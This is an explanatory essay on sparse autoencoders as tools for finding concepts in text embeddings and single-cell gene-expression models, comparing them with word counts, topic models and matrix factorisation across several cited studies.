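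With word counts, all words are equally different from one another. Replacing one word with another lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the squared distance is 2 whether "dog" becomes "puppy" or "tax". Two texts on the same subject can therefore look different if their authors chose different words, just as two images of the same object can look different in pixels if the object has moved.

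Peng and colleagues give an example of two news headlines that both activated a unit for protests and dissent. One is "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest", and the other asks why people in Mexico are taking to the streets. The headlines share only the word "the", and the squared distance between their word counts is 15. Replacing "Protest" with "Revenge" in the first headline would change its subject, but the squared distance from the original would be only 2.

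A *topic model* can partly overcome this by describing each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of weighted words. The topics correspond to atoms, although many topic models use probabilities instead of squared error. If "protest", "march" and "streets" often occur in the same documents, they can end up in the same topic, which a reader can understand from its list of words. However, a headline has few words from which to identify its topic. Ordinary word counts also discard word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same counts.

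An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained language model produces for a whole text. Texts with similar meanings can have similar embeddings even when they share few words, because the model has learned from far more text than the collection a researcher wants to describe.

An SAE trained on embeddings of speeches in the US Congress had a unit for criticism of Congress's failure to act. It activated on speeches that objected to "doing nothing" and on one that complained that a bill contained no action. These words are common in speeches on every subject, so a word list would describe the concept poorly. Peng and colleagues also cite a language-model unit for the Byzantine Empire that activated on texts in English, French and Spanish.

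Other units, like the "Stark" unit from the random network, add little to the raw words. For example, the congressional SAE had a unit for people named Katie or Kathryn.

### Finding patterns in a collection of texts

Peng and colleagues describe a study by Movva and others (2025) that compared the two approaches directly. Movva and others wanted to find out what distinguishes texts with different outcomes, such as headlines that attract more or fewer readers. They trained an SAE on embeddings, selected the units that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests receive more engagement".

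The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, *n-grams* (counts of words and short phrases), direct prompting of a language model, or a version that selected individual numbers from the embedding without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

This is good evidence that an SAE on learned features can be more useful than word counts for exploring text. Peng and colleagues do not say how large the advantage was, and Movva was a lead author of both papers, so an independent replication would help. The methods compared also differed in more than their target. Training an SAE on word counts, with the same procedure for selecting and describing units, would show how much of the gain came from the embeddings.

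Both methods used the same kind of learned features, but the one with an SAE gave better hypotheses than the one with the unprocessed embedding. The embedding alone therefore does not explain the improvement, and sparse units made its information easier to use.

SAEs have done less well when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. Peng and colleagues describe a test of 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used SAE units did no better than one that used the language model's activations directly. They attribute this to information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. SAEs are more useful when the concept is unknown, because they provide a list of candidates.

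Counting words is still a sensible first step for finding patterns in wording. In another study that Peng and colleagues cite, researchers used an SAE to find that the larger of two language models was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Comparing word counts might have revealed the same difference with much less work.

### Gene counts and gene lists

*Single-cell RNA sequencing* estimates how active each gene is by counting RNA molecules in individual cells. It produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, often with many thousands of columns. Researchers can factorise this table directly into a small number of atoms, which each assign a weight to every gene. In *non-negative matrix factorisation*, neither the weights nor the activations can be negative, so the method models a cell's counts as a sum of weighted gene lists.

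These lists can be easy for a biologist to interpret, without needing a language model to guess what each atom means. If an atom's largest weights belong to MKI67, TOP2A and CDK1, for instance, it probably represents cell division.

Large values dominate squared error in raw counts, as they do in pixels. Suppose one gene's count rises from 1,000 to 1,100 and another's rises from 0 to 3. The first change contributes 10,000 to the squared distance and the second contributes 9, although switching on a gene may be much more important. Taking the logarithm of 1 plus each count reduces the first contribution to about 0.009 and the second to about 1.92. The atoms are still lists of genes, so they remain almost as easy to read.

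An SAE on learned features has no gene lists to read, because its atoms are directions in a network's activations. To interpret a unit, researchers have to work out which genes affect it. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, did this in three steps:

1. Take a cell that strongly activates the unit, and find the most similar cell that does not activate it.
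2. Replace the value of one gene in the first cell with its value in the second.
3. Measure how far the unit's activation falls, then repeat this for every gene.

If the activation is 4 and replacing gene A reduces it to 1, gene A scores 3. If replacing gene B leaves the activation at 4, gene B scores zero, even if its level differs greatly between the two cells. The method therefore shows which genes the unit responds to, not just which ones differ. But it takes a lot of computation, since interpreting one unit with 1,200 genes, 10 cells and 3 similar cells for each can take 36,000 replacements.

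Claye and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained on single-cell data, scGPT and scVI. An immunologist examined 20 random units and 20 random neurons from each network without knowing which were which. The units were easier to interpret, with meanings such as "cytotoxic lymphocyte" and the movement of cells towards chemical signals. Still, nearly half of the units had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an automated search of known biological processes.

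As with language models, comparing units with neurons does not show whether the units are more readable than atoms learned from the raw data. That would be easy to test in the same experiment, because the expert could also judge gene lists from a factorisation of the same cells' counts.

### A simulation with known causes

In real cells, no one knows the full set of causes that a dictionary should recover. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) therefore simulates counts for 20,000 genes from 100 hidden gene programs. The simulation draws a strength for each program, adds technical noise, and then switches off about 70 of the programs, depending on the cell type. Each gene's count is the sum of the active programs connected to it.

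Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress the counts into 150 numbers, then trained SAEs on those numbers. She compared the SAEs with three standard ways of finding directions in data: PCA, independent component analysis (ICA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). The table shows the highest correlation between a learned component and the programs' strengths at three stages of the simulation.

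| Method | Active programs | Programs with noise | Original programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| PCA | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ICA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVD | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The SAE did slightly better than PCA on the active programs, which directly determine the counts, but worse than all three alternatives on the original programs. Schuster concludes that SAEs have no advantage over simple methods for recovering causes that researchers already have in mind. She considers them useful instead for suggesting unknown causes and for letting researchers change a cell's features along a chosen direction.

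The simulation would also have been an ideal test of raw counts as a target. If M is the table of connections between genes and programs, and z is the list of active program strengths, the simulated counts are

y = Mz

An SAE with a linear decoder assumes exactly this form, with the columns of M as its atoms and about 30 of the 100 programs active in each cell. An SAE trained on the counts could in principle learn the true gene lists. Training it on the autoencoder's features may make those lists harder to recover, because the autoencoder compresses the counts nonlinearly. The simulation would show whether the learned features helped at all, but success there might not carry over to real counts, which are noisier.

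Schuster also trained SAEs on features of real bone-marrow cells. One unit became more active as cells developed into red blood cells. When she increased the unit's activity, the predicted changes in gene activity involved processes such as the transport of oxygen and carbon dioxide.

An automated search linked 82% of the active units to at least one term in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. But units matched 96 terms on average. Some terms overlap because the catalogue has both broad and narrow ones, but so many matches make it hard to say what a unit represents. With features from Geneformer, a larger network, the average was 49. The similarity between the two sets of units was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

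### Known biology without much regulation

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. For each unit, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether any gene group in five biological databases contained unusually many of them. Depending on the network and layer, 29–59% of units matched at least one group. Geneformer units represented processes such as cell division, DNA repair and immune signalling.

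In Geneformer, the first two layers had the highest share of units with a match, at 57–59%. The network represents each gene in a cell as a token, so an early unit may simply respond to a set of related genes, much as some language-model units respond to particular words. A network with random weights would be a useful control, as would gene lists learned from the counts.

Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's units are invisible to SVD, but he compared about 4,600 units in each layer with only the 50 leading SVD directions. Since the units mostly point in very different directions, 50 could never have matched more than a small share of them. He also applied SVD to the network's activations, so the result is not evidence about gene counts.

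Setting units to zero gave better evidence that Geneformer uses them. Across 50 units with known biological matches, the effect on the matching genes was typically 2.36 times the effect on other genes. The same test on scGPT found no such difference, perhaps because Kendiukhov no longer had the original gene values and had to give every gene the same one.

He then tested whether the units capture how genes control one another. A *transcription factor* is a protein that switches other genes on or off. He used data from experiments that reduced the activity of one gene at a time in human leukaemia cells. If Geneformer had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, reducing that factor should change units related to those genes.

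Some unit changed in 92 of the 100 experiments he examined. But the changes matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors he tested. When he trained the SAE on a wider range of tissues, the number rose to 5, but none of the original 3 was among them. The matches may therefore be little more than chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but not which ones control others. That is plausible, because a network trained only to predict gene activity can often do well without learning what causes what. However, each experiment included only 20 altered cells, and the database of known targets is incomplete.

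Running the same test on the gene counts would help explain the failure. If reducing a transcription factor clearly changed its known targets in the counts but not in the units, Geneformer or the SAE must have lost that information. If the counts showed no clear change either, the test would have been too weak to reveal what Geneformer had learned.
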